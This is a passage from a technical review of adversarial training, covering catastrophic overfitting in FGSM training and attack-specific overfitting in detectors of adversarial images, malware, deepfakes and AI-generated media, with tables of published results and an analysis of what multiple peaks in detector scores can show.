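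The remedy is to measure accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 validation images after each epoch and replace the weights with their running average if accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value. In healthy runs it never fell by more than 6.5 points, while in every observed collapse it fell by at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch. With the threshold at 8 points, one run recovered and finished at 50.6% under AutoAttack, but with the threshold at 10, the same run reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.9%.

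The reset works only if the average stays robust. In plain FGSM training, the average eventually loses robustness too, and the method reached only 38.3%. The paper therefore combines the reset with a training loss that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Without the reset, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to below 8% under AutoAttack. With it, none of the four collapsed, and they averaged 50.5%, level with PGD training that also uses averaged weights. But the reset was triggered in only one of those four runs, so it directly rescued only one run in this comparison. The paper notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

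### Detecting the collapse during training

A sudden rise in FGSM accuracy to near or above clean accuracy suggests that the network has lost its robustness, but this sign usually appears only after the loss has happened. Regular checks with PGD are more reliable if they use enough steps. During one collapse in the weight-drift experiments, accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% while the network failed against 10-step PGD.

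Checking once per epoch also misses the warning period. In the weight-drift experiments, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, and an epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches of 128 images. The images that failed first were mostly those the network had classified with the smallest margins.

PertAlign, a measure from Teymourian and colleagues, takes much less computation to track because it doesn't need PGD. It is the cosine between the two input gradients in SORA, one at the start of the step and one at the end, and any single-step method already computes nearly everything needed to calculate it. In the FGSM run they show in detail, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged about 50 batches later, which leaves time to shorten the step or restore a saved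 model.

If the warning comes too late to prevent the collapse, going back to an earlier checkpoint recovers part of the robustness. Wong and colleagues recovered 38.9% accuracy under PGD in the run that started from a zero perturbation and 40.4% in the run whose step size was too large, compared with 46.1% for a run that never collapsed.

Validation can also miss a loss of robustness. In one collapsed run in the weight-drift experiments, validation accuracy was 59% under 10-step PGD, but test accuracy was only 26% under 50-step PGD. The paper suggests that the network had memorized the validation distribution. But the test attack also used more steps, so the 10-step attack may have been too weak. A final test with AutoAttack would reveal either problem.

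### What the remedies cost

The table compares methods under Pan and Yao's protocol, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Training time is relative to plain FGSM, and the spread is the standard deviation over seeds.

| Method | Training time | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 37.3 | 0.3 |
| Random-start FGSM | 0.95 | 43.1 | 5.3 |
| N-FGSM | 0.97 | 47.8 | 0.4 |
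| GradAlign | 2.81 | 48.0 | 0.6 |
| Adaptive ℓp | 1.02 | 46.8 | 0.1 |
| Adaptive ℓp with noisy start and output penalty | 1.42 | 49.6 | 0.2 |
| LIET | 1.31 | 50.0 | 0.2 |
| Output penalties with reset to averaged weights | about 1.9 | 50.5 | 0.2 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 3.52 | 50.5 | 0.2 |

The time for the reset method is estimated from its reported 1.05 hours per run. LIET, a 2025 method, tries to remove label information during training. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% instead of zero because the protocol keeps the best validation checkpoint and can use averaged weights, which hides most collapses.

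Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this holds mainly against PGD without averaged weights, which scored 44.3%. None of the single-step methods in their comparison beat PGD with averaged weights on this dataset, although several came within a point using less than half the computation. N-FGSM is a sensible first choice when training time matters most, because it adds almost no computation to FGSM. It still needs monitoring because it failed on PathMNIST.

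SORA and the penalty on extreme weights are not in the table because their developers tested them in other settings. Both seem to add little computation. SORA reuses gradients that training already computes, and in a related experiment without an attack, the weight penalty lengthened training from 15.4 to 15.5 minutes. Fine-tuning after a collapse adds an epoch each time. GradAlign is the only one of these remedies that can require as much computation as the PGD training it was meant to replace.

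### Do the explanations agree?

The explanations mostly describe different parts of the same failure. The bent loss curve explains why FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations, and a concentrated gradient could make its full-sized step especially unreliable. Label information in the perturbation gives the network a way to lower its loss without becoming robust. Weight drift would explain why training does not recover afterwards. Wei and colleagues report that the network almost completely loses features shared between classes during the collapse, but their measurement doesn't show whether this causes the loss of robustness or results from it.

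The explanations differ on whether the collapse lowers the training loss. In the one-dimensional example, the bent curve has a lower training loss, so ordinary optimization leads to it. The backdoor account also implies that the collapse lowers the loss. In the weight-drift experiments, however, the collapsed weights had no lower training loss than the averaged ones. Repeating that measurement without label smoothing, and comparing the weights just before and just after the collapse, would help settle this.

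Researchers also disagree about where the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a small number of extreme weights form the harmful pathway. In the weight-drift experiments, the changes were spread widely through the network. Restoring the groups of weights that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD from 4% to only 13%, well below the 41% measured before the collapse. Both could be correct, since a layer can contain a few extreme weights and many small changes. Resetting only the extreme weights in a collapsed network would test the backdoor account more directly than penalizing them throughout training, because a penalty may prevent the collapse for other reasons.

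## Detectors that recognise only the attacks they were trained on

A detector can also fit its training attack too closely. If it learns only the traces that one attack leaves on an image or a program, it may accept inputs that an attacker alters in another way. Researchers have found this overfitting in detectors of adversarial images, malware and deepfakes. Training on attacks is still useful, because a detector trained without them can fail almost completely once an attacker takes its score into account.

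### How to train a detector against attacks

The developer has to decide which inputs count as positive, which inputs to perturb, and whether the attack should fool the classifier, the detector or both. Yin and colleagues train one detector for each class, so ten for MNIST. For the class k detector, the positive examples are unaltered images of class k, and the negative examples are images of other classes, perturbed to raise the detector's score. A high score therefore means that an image looks like a genuine member of class k.

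They call the method asymmetrical adversarial training because the attack changes only the negative examples. The objective for detector k is

min over θₖ of E(x not in class k) [ max over δ in Δ of L(hₖ(x + δ), 0) ] + E(x in class k) [ L(hₖ(x), 1) ]

Here hₖ is the detector's output, θₖ stands for its parameters, and 0 and 1 are the labels of negative and positive examples. Training repeats these steps:

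1. Draw some images of class k and an equal number from the other classes.
2. Run PGD on the images from the other classes, moving each one toward a higher score from detector k.
3. Label the perturbed images 0 and the unaltered images of class k 1.
4. Update the detector to lower its loss on both groups.

Suppose the detector for 7s gives an unaltered image of a 1 a probability of 0.05 of being a genuine 7. The loss on that image is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, so the image has little effect on the next update. If PGD raises the probability to 0.6, the loss becomes −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and the effect is much larger.

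When the system is in use, a perturbed image reaches detector k only if the classifier has labelled it k. Yin and colleagues drop this condition during training, so the attack has to fool only the detector and can search a larger set of perturbations. The training loss is therefore an upper bound on the loss in use.

They tested two systems. In the first, an ordinary classifier proposes a class, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. The second has no separate classifier. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is low. One attack on the first system summed two aims, fooling the classifier and fooling the detectors, in a single loss. It worked poorly because the classifier's answer kept flipping while the detector's score stayed low. A simpler attack worked better. It pushed the image toward a wrong class until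 the classifier got it wrong, then raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes. This second attack was the most effective one against the first system on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The detectors held up well when the attack took more steps. For the MNIST detector of 0s, trained at ε = 0.3, the AUC was 99.96% under both 200 and 2,000 steps. The AUCs of the ten CIFAR-10 detectors, trained at ε = 8/255, ranged from 79% to 96%. Yin and colleagues chose the CIFAR-10 models by their results on the test set, so they say they make no claim about generalization. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues designed a stronger adaptive attack on the method and measured lower robustness than the original evaluation had.

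### Larger budgets and coarser steps

The ordinary MNIST classifier that Yin and colleagues used for comparison was trained at ε = 0.3 and failed almost completely against attacks at ε = 0.4. The MNIST system built from detectors alone was also trained at 0.3 but still resisted attacks at 0.4. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier lost much less robustness than the MNIST one when the attack budget grew.

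The individual MNIST detectors also performed well against attacks they weren't trained on. The detector of 0s had an AUC of 99.4% when the attack budget grew to 0.5, and 96.4% under ℓ2 attacks of length 5. But these figures may overstate the robustness of the whole system, because the AUC describes one detector's scores across many images, while an attacker can pick whichever of the nine detectors for the wrong digits is easiest to fool.

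The size of the PGD steps used in training mattered a great deal. Yin and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 detectors that differed only in step size, both with a small budget of 2/255 and ten steps per attack.

| Test attack | AUC after training with steps of 0.5/255 (%) | AUC after training with steps of 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 0.5/255 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| 40 steps of 0.1/255 | 98.9 | 88.5 |

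The detector trained with coarse steps looked like the better of the two under the coarser, 10-step attack, so a developer who tested only with that attack would have chosen the wrong detector. It learned to separate attacked training images from genuine ones perfectly in fewer than 100 updates, but its AUC on unaltered test images fell to about 95% and never recovered. Yin and colleagues suggest that coarse steps produce images that are essentially noise, which a detector can easily learn to recognize without learning much about the class. The failure resembles catastrophic overfitting, even though the training attack took ten steps instead of one.

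Detectors can also overfit to their training examples. The gap between training and test AUC under attack was wider at 8/255 than at 2/255. A gap alone doesn't establish robust overfitting, and AUC doesn't show whether the scores have multiple peaks.

### Perturbing only one side

Asymmetrical training leaves the positive examples unaltered, so the detector is never trained on genuine inputs that an attacker has changed to look suspicious. Suppose that, on a one-dimensional scale, genuine inputs lie between 0 and 1, unfamiliar ones lie between 2 and 3, and an attacker can move any input by up to 0.4. If training perturbs only the unfamiliar inputs, they can fall as low as 1.6, so a threshold of 1.1 still separates the two groups. But an attacker can then move a genuine input from 1 to 1.4 and get it rejected. If training perturbs both groups, the threshold has to lie between 1.4 and 1.6,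 where neither attack works.

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) studies a two-dimensional version of this problem, using small networks trained as out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. The example had two regions of familiar inputs, one for each class, and two regions of outliers, far enough apart for a perfectly robust solution to exist. A network trained without attacks separated the unaltered points but failed under attack. Training with attacks on only the familiar points protected those points but let perturbed outliers evade detection, while training with attacks on only the outliers protected the outliers but not the familiar points. The network trained with attacks on both made no mistakes within the perturbation budget.

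Results on real images are less clear-cut. The table gives AUCs for detectors that treat CIFAR-10 images as familiar and CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, with attacks at 8/255. Outlier exposure is ordinary training with extra unfamiliar images, and ATOM is an earlier method that perturbs some of those extra images.

| Method | Inputs perturbed in training | No attack (%) | Attack on unfamiliar images (%) | Attack on familiar images (%) | Attack on both (%) |
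|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | None | 90.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | Unfamiliar | 91.4 | 49.8 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| TRADES | Familiar | 71.7 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 44.5 |
| HALO | Both | 83.4 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 48.9 |

As predicted, ATOM's AUC is far lower when the attack changes familiar images. TRADES perturbed only familiar images in training, yet it did about equally well against attacks on familiar and unfamiliar images, so training against one kind of attack sometimes protects against the other. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method, HALO, did better than both, but it was still no better than guessing when both kinds of image were attacked at once. Its AUC on unaltered images was also about 7 points lower than that of outlier exposure.

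Whether the unprotected side matters depends on what an attacker has to gain. A self-driving car that rejects familiar road signs could be dangerous. But the developer of a harmless program has no reason to disguise it as malware, so many malware detectors train only with attacks on malware.

### Malware detectors trained on different attacks

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared five attacks used to train one kind of detector. The detector represents each Windows program as a list of 22,761 ones and zeros, each recording whether the program contains a particular call to the operating system. The attacker may add calls but not remove them, so that the malware keeps working. With only three possible calls, for example, malware with the features (1, 0, 0) could become (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 1).

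Gradient attacks have to be adapted to this setting because each feature records whether a program makes a particular call, so its final value must be 0 or 1. dFGSM takes 50 small steps through the values between 0 and 1 and then rounds each value at a fixed threshold. rFGSM does the same with random thresholds. BGA can switch on many features in each step, choosing those with relatively large gradients, while BCA switches on only one. The fifth attack, from Grosse and colleagues, raises the network's output for "harmless" instead of its loss. The table gives the percentage of test malware that evaded each detector.

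| Training attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

The detector trained on BCA is the clearest case of attack-specific overfitting. BCA evaded it 7.9% of the time, but dFGSM and rFGSM evaded it 99.5% of the time, almost as often as they evaded the detector trained without attacks. The detector failed because BCA searched the permitted changes badly. All five attacks only add calls, so the test attacks didn't go beyond the changes permitted in training, as they do when a classifier trained at ε = 0.3 is tested at 0.4. BCA can add at most 50 of the 22,761 calls, and it was also by far the weakest attack on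 the detector trained without attacks.

Training on rFGSM worked best, probably because random rounding produces more varied malware. Al-Dujaili and colleagues estimate that it exposed the network to about four times as many distinct malware samples as ordinary training, whereas BCA added almost none. Even so, the Grosse attack evaded the rFGSM detector 35% of the time. The detector's false-positive rate also rose from 8.2% to 11.8%.

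*A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) found a similar weakness in an Android malware detector trained on a version of PGD that could both add and remove features. When an attacker had full access to the detector, it caught 95.1% of malware altered by the training attack, but only 60.8% under the Grosse attack and 61.1% under BCA. Without adversarial training, a detector caught 1.1% under the training attack and none under the other two. The Grosse and BCA attacks change few features, and Li and colleagues argue that the training attack rarely produced such changes.

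The same detector did much better when the attacker altered malware to fool a substitute network and then tried it on the detector. It caught 97% of malware under the Grosse attack and all of it under BCA. Testing only with these transferred attacks would have hidden the weakness.

### Rising loss on attacked malware

Li and colleagues also looked at how one of their networks changed during training. It classified malware into five types rather than detecting it. They had developed the network for a 2019 competition whose organizers kept their attacks secret. Since they couldn't know which changes would preserve the malware's function, they trained on small perturbations that might break it.

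After the competition, the organizers released the labels for the test set. Loss on the attacked test malware rose considerably after about 10 epochs, while loss on unaltered test malware barely changed until almost epoch 100. Li and colleagues conclude that the network memorized the perturbations from training. The timing resembles that of robust overfitting, in which ordinary test performance also doesn't reveal the problem.

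But the attacked test set contained both new malware and different attacks, so the curve doesn't show whether the network memorized the perturbations or the training examples. Running the training attack on new malware would separate the two. The curve also shows loss instead of error, and loss can rise because a network becomes more confident in mistakes it was already making. In a separate comparison of finished networks, the adversarially trained one classified 72.0% of the attacked malware correctly and the ordinary one 63.5%, so training on imperfect perturbations still helped.

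### Requiring a detector to catch every attack

By 2022, researchers commonly tested detectors against one attack at a time. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) argued that this made detectors look better than they were, and proposed a stricter rule. The tester applies a set of attacks to each image and discards the altered versions that do not fool the classifier. The detector gets credit for an image only if it flags every version that remains.

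Suppose four attacks all fool the classifier on every image, and a detector catches each attack on 90% of the images. Under this rule, its detection rate would be 90% if it misses all four attacks on the same images, but only 60% if it misses each attack on different images. The average over the attacks would be 90% in both cases.

Granese and colleagues illustrated the problem with two overlapping clouds of points and a simple classifier. Attacks that maximized cross-entropy loss pushed points across the boundary between the classes, while attacks that maximized Gini impurity left points near the boundary, where the classifier was least certain. A detector trained on the cross-entropy attacks was 71% accurate on them and 62% accurate on the Gini attacks. For a detector trained on the Gini attacks, accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when it was tested on the cross-entropy attacks. The two attacks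 also had different budgets, 1.2 and 5, so the change of loss may not explain the whole drop.

On image datasets, they report that detectors trained on attack examples did no better under the strict rule than detectors trained only on clean images. Their attacks targeted only the classifier, so an adaptive attacker could do more damage.

### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar data

In practice, attackers and defenders may also have different training data and different networks. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested this on five detectors that label face images as real or fake. They trained the detectors on a single dataset, FaceForensics++, using 80% clean and 20% attacked images. The attacks were FGSM, 4-step PGD and FPBA, which targets detectors of AI-generated images and also alters an image's frequency patterns. The attack budget was 9/255.

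The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the five detectors misclassified on average when the attacker and defender used the same data and type of network.

| Training attack | PGD (%) | FGSM (%) | FPBA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
| FGSM | 50.6 | 0.4 | 43.4 |
| FPBA | 52.3 | 32.1 | 1.4 |

Every detector became almost immune to the attack it was trained on but remained much more vulnerable to the other two. PGD almost never fooled the PGD-trained detectors, but FGSM, normally the weaker attack, fooled them 31.1% of the time. These detectors seem to have learned to recognize marks left by PGD instead of becoming robust to all small changes.

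This pattern probably arose partly because Serrano and colleagues made the test images by attacking ordinary detectors, then showed those images to the adversarially trained ones. The paper calls the matched case "white box", but the attacker had access only to an ordinary detector of the same type. A PGD attack run directly on the adversarially trained detector would probably succeed far more than 0.1% of the time. They also report no catastrophic overfitting, but they judged this from performance on clean images, which can stay high after a network has lost its robustness.

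Adversarial training helped much less on the second collection, Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a different face-swapping method. The figures in this table are averages over the three attacks.

| Training attack | Same data, same network type (%) | Same data, different type (%) | Other data, same type (%) | Other data, different type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
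| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| FGSM | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| FPBA | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |

PGD training cut the attacks' success rate from 85.7% to 20.2% in the matched case but raised it from 53.0% to 58.4% on the other collection. FGSM training raised it by 13 percentage points on that collection. Only FPBA training still lowered it there, though not by much.

Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had overfitted to the marks that the attacks left on the original data. Another possibility is that the detectors' scores all moved up or down together, which could make a fixed threshold produce more errors without changing AUC. On clean images from the second collection, adversarial training raised AUC from 79.8% to about 82%, so the detectors ranked real and fake images at least as well as before. Adjusting the threshold on a few images from the new collection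 would test whether the scores had shifted. The attack figures also count images that a detector might have misclassified without an attack, which are likely to be more common in unfamiliar data.

### What detector-aware training gains

A detector trained without attacks can be worse than useless against an attacker who knows how it works. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured this in *Learning to Verify*. They keep an ordinary classifier fixed and add a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. If the classifier calls an image a cat, the suspicion score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to "cat". They set a separate threshold for each class so that the system rejects about 5% of clean images.

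The verifier's training uses 7-step PGD at 8/255 to search for images that make the classifier predict a particular wrong class, stop the verifier from predicting the correct one, and produce activations in the classifier similar to those of genuine images of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels. A further loss term keeps its outputs on clean images close to the classifier's.

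When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the adversarial part of this training on CIFAR-10, AUC under a PGD attack on the whole system fell from 81.66% to 0.98%. An AUC this far below 50% means attacked images almost always looked less suspicious than clean ones. The share of successful attacks that the system accepted rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Four other detectors without adversarial training did about as badly when attacks targeted their own scores, accepting at least 97% of attacks on average on each dataset.

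The large gain came from attacking the verifier during training. Imitating the wrong class's internal activity was less useful. Without that part of the attack, average AUC on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 83.2% instead of 79.1%, although the verifier classified clean images less accurately.

The next table compares the complete method's results against PGD, which was used in training, with its results against an ℓ2 attack that the verifier had not seen. "Accepted" is the share of successful attacks that the system failed to flag.

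| Dataset | PGD, AUC (%) | PGD, accepted (%) | ℓ2 attack, AUC (%) | ℓ2 attack, accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.1 | 57.2 | 64.5 | 95.6 |
| SVHN | 80.8 | 56.9 | 71.5 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 | 79.9 | 51.3 | 87.9 | 37.6 |

Even against its training attack, the system accepted more than half of the successful attacks. It performed about as well against two other ℓ∞ attacks that Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe as unseen. This is weak evidence of generalization, because both attacks had the same norm and budget as the training attack, and one ended with PGD steps aimed at the verifier.

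The ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10 also shows that AUC can be misleading. The system had an AUC of 64.5%, well above chance, but flagged only 4.4% of these attacks, a lower rate than the 5.6% of clean images it flagged by mistake. Most attacked images scored higher than a typical clean image but stayed below the threshold.

The verifier may have failed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but not on the larger photographs of STL-10, because the perturbations were larger relative to the smaller images. The ℓ2 budget was 3 on all three datasets. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, a perturbation of length 3 changes each pixel value by almost 14/255, well beyond the 8/255 allowed in training. On an STL-10 image at its full width of 96 pixels, the same length changes each value by less than 5/255. Repeating the CIFAR-10 test with an ℓ2 budget of about 1, which gives the same change per value as on STL-10, would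 help show whether the failure came from the size of the perturbations or from the different norm.

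## What several peaks in a detector's scores can and cannot show

A detector that recognizes some attacks and misses others may give high scores to the attacks it has learned and low scores to the rest, so a plot of its scores on attacked inputs could have two peaks. Several peaks are therefore a plausible symptom of attack-specific overfitting, but this link is only a hypothesis, and no published study appears to have established that they are a reliable sign. The closest measurements show that several peaks can have other causes and that a detector can fail badly when its scores have only one peak.

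### When two groups make two peaks

Training on an attack raises the detector's score on inputs that carry that attack's traces. Nothing in the training loss directly raises the score on perturbations without those traces, so their scores may stay close to those of clean inputs. If a share p of the attacked inputs in a test set is familiar to the detector, the distribution of the scores s is a mixture:

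f(s) = p · f₁(s) + (1 − p) · f₂(s)

Here f₁ is the distribution for familiar attacks and f₂ the one for unfamiliar attacks.

A mixture of two groups doesn't always have two peaks. Suppose the groups are equal in size and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. A bell curve bends downward within σ of its centre and upward farther out. The mixture dips halfway between the two centres only if both curves bend upward there, so each centre must be more than σ from the midpoint, and the centres more than 2σ apart. Otherwise, the groups merge into one peak, however many inputs the test set contains.

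Groups of unequal size have to be farther apart, because the slope of the larger one can hide the smaller one. Let d be half the distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations. The mixture has two peaks exactly when d is greater than 1 and

|ln(p/(1 − p))| < 2 ln(d − √(d² − 1)) + 2d√(d² − 1)

| Distance between centres | Smallest share at which the smaller group has its own peak |
|---|---|
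| 2σ or less | Never |
| 2.5σ | 38% |
| 3σ | 19% |
| 4σ | 1.3% |
| 5σ | 0.02% |

These shares apply to the exact distribution. In a sample, the smaller group also needs enough inputs for its peak to stand out from random bumps, and 0.02% of 10,000 inputs is only two.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every group. Clean inputs centre on −2, familiar attacks on 4 and unfamiliar attacks on −1. Familiar attacks make up 70% of the attacked inputs. The two attack groups are 5 standard deviations apart, so the attacked inputs have two clear peaks. The detection rates follow from the threshold:

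1. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the clean centre, at −2 + 1.645 = −0.355.
2. The familiar attacks centre 4.355 above this threshold, so the detector catches almost 100% of them.
3. The unfamiliar attacks centre 0.645 below it, so the detector catches about 26% of them.
4. Overall, it catches 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 26%, or about 78%.

The problem is less visible in the AUC, which is almost 1 for familiar attacks and 0.76 for unfamiliar ones, or about 0.93 overall (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.76). If unfamiliar attacks made up only 5% of the attacked inputs, the AUC would be 0.99 and the overall detection rate 96%, although the detector would still miss about three-quarters of the unfamiliar attacks. A plot of the attacked scores would still have a small peak near −1. Looking at peaks is most useful in a case like this, where the averages obscure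 a weakness that is visible in the plot.

Suppose a developer tests only the unfamiliar attacks. The scores have one peak, at −1, and the detector still catches only 26% of the attacks. A single peak is therefore no evidence that a detector generalizes. Moving the groups shows that the number of peaks is only weakly related to the detection rate. In every row of the table, the clean scores and the threshold are the same as before.

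| Centre, familiar attacks | Centre, unfamiliar attacks | Peaks among attacked inputs | Detection rate, familiar (%) | Detection rate, unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 100 | 26 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 1 | 90 | 26 |
| None tested | −1 | 1 | n/a | 26 |

In the second row, the detector gives familiar attacks higher scores than unfamiliar ones but catches both. In the third row, it misses most unfamiliar attacks, even though the groups' scores are too close together to form separate peaks.

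Real attacks may not fall into two groups either. If a test set varies ε continuously, so that the centres spread evenly from −1 to 4, the attacked scores have a single broad peak. The detector then catches 84% of all attacks but still only 26% of the weakest.

Two peaks in a detector's scores can suggest overfitting only if they appear among the attacked inputs alone. When clean and attacked inputs are plotted together, an excellent detector should also produce two peaks, because it should give clean inputs low scores and attacked inputs high ones. In the original example, plotting equal numbers of each gives one peak near −1.8 and another at 4. The scores of the unfamiliar attacks merge with the clean peak, so the plot looks like that of an excellent detector.

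The number of peaks also depends on the scale used for the scores. Many detectors convert a raw output z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes large outputs toward 0 or 1. If the raw outputs follow one bell curve centred on zero, the probabilities have two peaks whenever the curve's standard deviation is above √2, or about 1.4. With a standard deviation of 2, the peaks are at about 0.02 and 0.98. The conversion keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUC stays the same, and so do the detector's decisions if the threshold is converted too.

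### Different attacks on an ordinary detector

Attacked inputs can fall into separate groups even when the detector has never trained on an attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, found this in detectors that distinguish real images from AI-generated ones. They measured the entropy of each prediction, a number that describes how uncertain it is:

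H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the detector gives to "fake". Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5. It is 0.67 when p is 0.6 and 0.008 when p is 0.999.

Successful white-box attacks, which use the detector's gradients, tended to produce lower entropy than clean images. Successful black-box attacks, which have no access to the gradients, often produced higher entropy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a white-box attack can keep changing the image until the detector is confidently wrong, while a black-box attack tends to leave the image near the decision boundary. A test set that mixed the two attacks could have entropy peaks on both sides of the peak for clean images. Overfitting to a training attack can't explain this pattern, because these detectors were trained only on clean images.

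Even a single attack may produce two groups, one for its successes and one for its failures. With PGD, the images that fooled the detector had moved much farther in its internal features than the images that did not. These distances were measured in features rather than scores, but a detector computes its score from those features, so the two groups may well be visible in the scores too.

The attacker can also move the peaks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a defence that sets a lower and an upper limit on entropy, treats any image outside them as attacked, and reverses the detector's answer for that image. They tested it with two adaptive attacks meant to keep entropy in the normal range: PGD with a budget of only 1/255, and an ℓ2 attack that was not set to gain extra confidence once the answer flipped. Average accuracy under these attacks was between 14% and 37% for four detectors on two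 datasets.

Adding a second check raised the averages to between 58% and 91%. The check measures how much the detector's output changes after random blurring, cropping and flipping. Neither attack targeted this check, so these figures may be too favourable. The failure of the entropy limits alone is more informative, because it shows that an attacker can partly choose where attacked inputs fall on a score scale. A peak in one evaluation may therefore be absent from the next.

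### Labels, score definitions and new sources

The labels used in training can produce two peaks without any attack. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with label smoothing on clean images alone and plotted its logits, the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. The logits separated into two peaks much more clearly than those of a network trained with ordinary labels, and their range was 1.2 instead of about 20.

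Their explanation is that ordinary labels reward the network for continually widening the gap between the logits of the correct and wrong classes, while smoothed labels set a finite target for that gap. With a smoothing strength of 0.75 and ten classes, the target probability is 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each wrong one. The ideal difference between their logits is therefore ln(0.25/0.083), or about 1.1, which is close to the measured range and supports the explanation. On this account, one peak belongs to the correct class and the other to the nine wrong ones. The plot describes a classifier rather than an attack detector, but it shows that two peaks can be the intended result of the training loss.

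Some detector scores have a similar structure built in. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train their verifier with label smoothing of 0.05, so the suspicion score should be near 0.05 when the verifier agrees with the classifier and near 1 when it confidently prefers another class. Two peaks in this score might only reflect whether the verifier and classifier agree.

A change in the data can split the scores too. In *I Can Hear You*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained RawNet3, a leading detector of AI-generated voices, on one public dataset and plotted its scores for four sets of fake recordings: unaltered recordings from the same dataset, corrupted ones, attacked ones and recordings from newer voice generators. The scores shifted greatly between the sets. Pooling all four could easily produce several peaks, and adversarial training would not be the cause, because this detector was not adversarially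 trained.

The split persisted after they retrained the detector on a much larger and more varied collection. The retrained detector was highly accurate on fakes from voice generators covered in training, but it caught only 75.9% of fakes from seven sources outside the training data. As in the worked example, the scores mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but here the groups differ by source rather than by attack. A developer who responded to the two peaks by adding more attacks to the training data would not address the cause.

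### Failures that leave a single peak

Adversarial training can also make a detector give similar scores to groups it should separate. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied it to detectors of AI-generated images, the adversarially trained detector whose outputs they plotted gave nearly identical scores to real and fake images. For CNNSpot, a detector based on a convolutional network, PGD training reduced clean accuracy on one dataset from 99.9% to 50.6% and raised accuracy under PGD attack from zero to 49.9%. This increase was not robustness, because a detector that gives every image the same answer, and whose scores would therefore form one narrow peak, is right half the time on a balanced test set under any attack.

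They attribute the collapse to mutual information staying around zero during adversarial training on AI-generated images, meaning that the detector's internal features did almost nothing to reduce uncertainty about the label. They report no such collapse when the same type of network learned to tell dogs from cats. One plausible reason is that a perturbation within the budget can erase the faint traces left by an image generator but still leaves a dog recognizable.

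The paper's results vary more across detectors and training methods than its description of a consistent collapse suggests. After TRADES training on the same dataset, UnivFD kept 95.5% clean accuracy but had zero accuracy under PGD, so it could still separate unaltered images but had not become robust. The deepfake detectors that Serrano and colleagues trained partly on attacked images did not collapse either.

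A strong attack can have a similar effect on detectors that were not adversarially trained. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) reports that, under PGD at 8/255, three of five image detectors produced indistinguishable score distributions for real and fake images, and the other two misclassified nearly every image. If an attack moves real images to the fake side and fake images to the real side, a plot without labels could show the same two peaks before and after, even though the detector now misclassifies every image.

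Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier failed against an unfamiliar ℓ2 attack, which is a real parallel to the worked example. At a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, it caught 38.8% of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 but only 2.7% of the ℓ2 attacks.

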